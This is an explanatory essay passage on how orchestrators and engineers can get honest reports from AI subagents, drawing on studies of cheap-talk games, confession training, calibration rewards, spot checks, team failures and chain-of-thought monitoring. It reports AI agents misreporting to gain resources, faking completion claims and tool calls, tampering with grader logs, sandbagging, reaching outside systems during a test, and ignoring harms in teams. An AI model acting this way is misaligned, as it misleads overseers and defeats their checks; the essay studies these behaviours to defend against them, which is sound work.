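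Few experiments have tested language models in the games used to study misreporting between firms. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) had 11 older models, including GPT-4, play the forecast game of Özer, Zheng and Chen, with instructions to maximise profit. As manufacturers, all 11 sent higher reports when their private forecasts were higher. As suppliers, ten built more capacity after higher reports, while the smallest model did not respond significantly to them.

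The models thus showed the same general pattern as people and did not treat the reports as worthless. But reports can be higher when the true value is higher and still overstate it. The models may also have learned about the original experiment from their training data.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as reporters in Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk game. The models knew the true number and their own bias. They usually reported the sum of the two, whereas the theory predicts that they would name a range. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum.

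A receiver that knows the bias can subtract it and recover the truth. With a bias of 0.12, the messages conveyed 82% of the available information, compared with 18% in the most informative equilibrium. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

Some of the models could have been vaguer. When the researchers told them how many ranges the equilibrium had, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct range in 84 to 99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80%. The four models without extended reasoning never did. But switching to ranges usually lowered a model's payoff, because the receiver was a statistical program that had already learned to interpret that model's messages. The experiment therefore does not show what the models would do if being vague raised their payoff. It also involved no training, so the models could not learn to exaggerate more in response to a receiver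 that corrected for small exaggerations.

False claims of completion are harder for an orchestrator to correct than exaggeration by a constant amount, which it can subtract. If a subagent reports "done" whether it succeeded or failed, the orchestrator can't tell from the report which happened.

Agents were less honest in an experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). One agent knew the value of several targets and described them to a second agent, which could not check the descriptions. The second agent chose a target, and the first then took one of those left. The agents were supposed to do well together, but the first also gained from getting a good target for itself. It misreported in 72 of 128 cases. A subagent is in a similar position when it reports on a resource it would also gain from using.

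Other experiments use the Beer Game, in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory order from one another and small changes in demand turn into large swings in orders. *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (2025) found that sharing information reduced these swings, except perhaps among risk-seeking agents. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) found that agents' decisions could vary between runs even when demand and stocks were identical, which suggests that a single run is a poor test of an agent. These results show how agents use information, but they are little evidence of whether agents would report it honestly.

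### A separate reward for confessing

If the reward for a task encourages false claims, an engineer can add a second report with a reward of its own. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes this method, which it tested on a version of GPT-5 Thinking:

1. The model does the task, and a grader scores its answer as usual.
2. A message then asks for a *confession*. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and mentions any doubts.
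3. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and completeness.
4. That score affects only the training of the confession. A model that admits to cheating keeps whatever reward the cheating earned.

The second grader can be fooled too, so the method relies on honesty being the easier way to satisfy it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the tests. Tricking the tests is more likely to earn a reward. A lie in the confession might also succeed half the time, but the model can easily prove that it cheated by pointing to the trick, so an honest confession should convince the grader more often than a lie would.

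OpenAI tested this by training a model with a weak grader that was bad at counting words. The model learned to write false word counts after its sentences, and the grader became worse at spotting when the model had broken instructions. The same grader scored the model's confessions, but they became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That percentage is of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions. If it misbehaved in half of them, it failed to confess to 8.8% of its misbehaviour.

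Most missed confessions came from real confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model had not noticed. Confessions are therefore least useful when the subagent wrongly believes it has succeeded. Barak and colleagues also found that a later version of the training made confessions worse in a test of sandbagging. The model often admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to avoid a score that would block its release, which is what a regulator would most need to know.

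Rewarding a model for confessing resembles reducing fines for companies that report their own violations, except that the model gets full immunity. Its incentive to cheat is therefore no weaker than before. If engineers used its confessions to lower the reward for its original answers, further training could teach it not to confess. An orchestrator can still reject work after a confession, as long as the rejection is not used as a penalty in training.

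*Split Personality Training* (2026) separates honest reporting from task work more fully than OpenAI's method does. It trains the reporting into an add-on that is switched off while the model does its tasks, so this training cannot change how the model does them. OpenAI's method trains the same parameters for both, which could in theory make the model worse at its tasks.

### A reward for accurate confidence

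In the checking example, the orchestrator needed a probability from each subagent. Training that rewards only correct answers gives a model no reason to state its confidence accurately. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) found that such training makes models' confidence less accurate, and proposed a reward that subtracts a quadratic penalty:

reward = *x* − (*q* − *x*)²

Here *x* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the confidence the model states. A subagent with a 60% chance of success gets an average reward of 0.36 if it reports 60%, and 0.24 if it reports 95%. With honest reports, the average reward is the square of the chance of success, so the model also gets a higher reward by improving at the task. The paper reports that this training improved both accuracy and calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same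 penalty in a newer method that also draws on the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

The choice of penalty matters more for a model than for a human forecaster, because the model also controls whether its answer is right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a logarithmic penalty could reward deliberate failure. Under this penalty, a model that gives a wrong answer on purpose and states a confidence of zero scores 0. If it tries a task with a 60% chance of success and honestly reports that confidence, its average reward is 0.60 − 0.67, or −0.07. It would score higher by deliberately failing any task where its chance of success is below about 65%.

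The quadratic penalty avoids rewarding deliberate failure only if it is not too large. If an engineer doubled it to make reported confidence more accurate, a subagent would score higher by deliberately failing any task with less than a 50% chance of success.

Training a model to report its confidence accurately also requires knowing which of its answers were right. If automated tests accept all correct work and 30% of faulty work, a model that succeeds 60% of the time passes the tests 72% of the time. It then learns to report 72% confidence, which predicts the test results rather than the quality of its work. If confident reports bring a subagent some other benefit, it will still exaggerate somewhat, as a developer would under the same rule.

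### Checking some of the work

An orchestrator can also keep reports honest by checking a few of them. Suppose a confident report earns a subagent 1 point, and the orchestrator checks one in ten such reports at random. A subagent that claims a 95% chance of success but has a 60% chance will fail and be checked 4% of the time, so a penalty above 25 points removes the gain from exaggerating. A subagent that does have a 95% chance is penalized only 0.5% of the time, so it still gains from an honest report if the penalty is below 200 points. In the earlier example, these checks would raise the total cost from 7.5 to 7.75. But penalties this rare may take many training examples to have any effect.

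Any check on a subagent's report must look at evidence other than the subagent's own account. Advani asked AI judges to read whole conversations and decide whether the agent had succeeded. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none of the judges scored above 0.65, because confident closing language misled them. A simple program trained on word patterns scored 0.83.

A judge does better if it compares each claim with the log. Yang and colleagues built a detector that splits a coding agent's report into claims and looks for support for each one earlier in the log. It scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports. The same AI model scored about 80% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. In the cases the researchers traced, sorting out a false claim took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's time.

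A failed check does not always mean the subagent lied. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* grades a failed run again before comparing it with the agent's claim, in case the first grade was wrong. *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of honesty under pressure, counts an agent as honest if it fails and says so. It also compares each run with one where the agent did the same task without pressure.

The log must be kept where the subagent can't alter it. In the tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's agents expected a grader to read their records and tried out ways of tampering with them. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls, the entries that record an agent's actions.

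The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports a case in which the evidence did not depend on the agent's account. The institute had accidentally set up a hacking test that was impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert.

Orchestrators often use another copy of the same model as the checker, and a copy may make the same mistake. Suppose a copy would find 80% of failures if its errors were independent, but half of all failures come from a misunderstanding that both copies share. It then finds only 40%. Checking a subtask with a 60% chance of success has an expected loss of 3.4 (1 for the check and 2.4 for the failures it misses), compared with 4 for no check. Even with honest reports, the total expected loss for the ten subtasks would be 19.5 instead of 7.5. A different model, or a test that runs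 the finished program, is less likely to miss the same failures.

### When nobody in the team is responsible

Teams of agents can fail even if every subagent reports honestly on its own part. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, they had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was required to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between the two requirements.

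Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. How a model behaves alone, or in one kind of team task, is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in another kind of team task.

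The researchers attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program. When they noticed that it would harm patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. Differences in testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task. The link was weaker for news recommendations, and a statistical link does not prove that these differences caused the gap.

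All of this can happen without a false report. A programmer that says its own module works may be right, while no one reports that the modules are dangerous together. Penalties for false claims would not help, because nobody was asked to assess the modules in combination.

Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. This held whether the reviewers were separate agents, the other programmers or the manager. The reviewers ran on the same model, so shared errors may be part of the reason, but the study did not test this. A group chat did not reliably help either.

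The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out what safety required of the whole system, and to make one programmer responsible for meeting those requirements, with permission to change any file. This combination also worked best when teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals. The study covers only Claude models, so teams built on other models may respond differently.

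### Visible reasoning as evidence

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, which can reveal that a report is false. For example, a subagent might note in its reasoning that a test failed, then report that it passed. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only the model's actions and outputs. In 2026 OpenAI still found its models' reasoning generally easy to monitor, but warned that this might not last.

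AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight could get worse. By December 2026, the institute was reporting signs that oversight had worsened. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* found that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. It also found that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

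An orchestrator should therefore draw weaker conclusions from reasoning that looks innocent. Suppose 20% of reports are false. If the reasoning reveals 80% of the false ones and never casts doubt on a true one, a report with innocent-looking reasoning has about a 5% chance of being false. If it reveals only 30%, the chance is about 15%. In the checking example, where a check is worthwhile if the chance of a false report is above 10%, the orchestrator could skip the check in the first case but not in the second.

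Confessions may be more robust, since OpenAI found that they still worked when the model had not reasoned visibly. But Barak and colleagues note that a model might confess honestly to what engineers ask about and leave out what they did not think to ask. Visible reasoning sometimes reveals these unexpected problems.

### What an orchestrator can do that a regulator cannot

An engineer can choose what a subagent's training rewards, while a regulator has no such control over what an AI company wants. A business that rents a model from another company usually has less control than the engineer. It can check and reject the model's work, but training has already shaped how the model reports.

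An orchestrator can also repeat a task, whereas a regulator cannot ask a developer to release the same model repeatedly and count the accidents. If the orchestrator runs the same subtask 20 times and accepts a subagent as reliable after at least 18 successes, a subagent with a 95% success rate passes 92% of the time and one with a 60% rate passes only 0.4% of the time. The orchestrator then no longer needs the subagent's opinion of its own reliability. The 20 checks add no work at first, because an orchestrator that distrusts reports would have checked all the results anyway.

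Some subtasks, such as sending a payment or deleting a file, cannot be repeated safely, though an engineer may be able to rehearse them in a copy of the system.

The large number of tasks also lets an orchestrator measure fairly rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that a subagent makes a certain kind of false report less than once in 10,000 tasks, the orchestrator needs about 30,000 checked reports without one. A system that completes 1,000 tasks a day could collect these in a month if it can check every report. But Feng and colleagues' experiment suggests that even a small change in training could make the result outdated.
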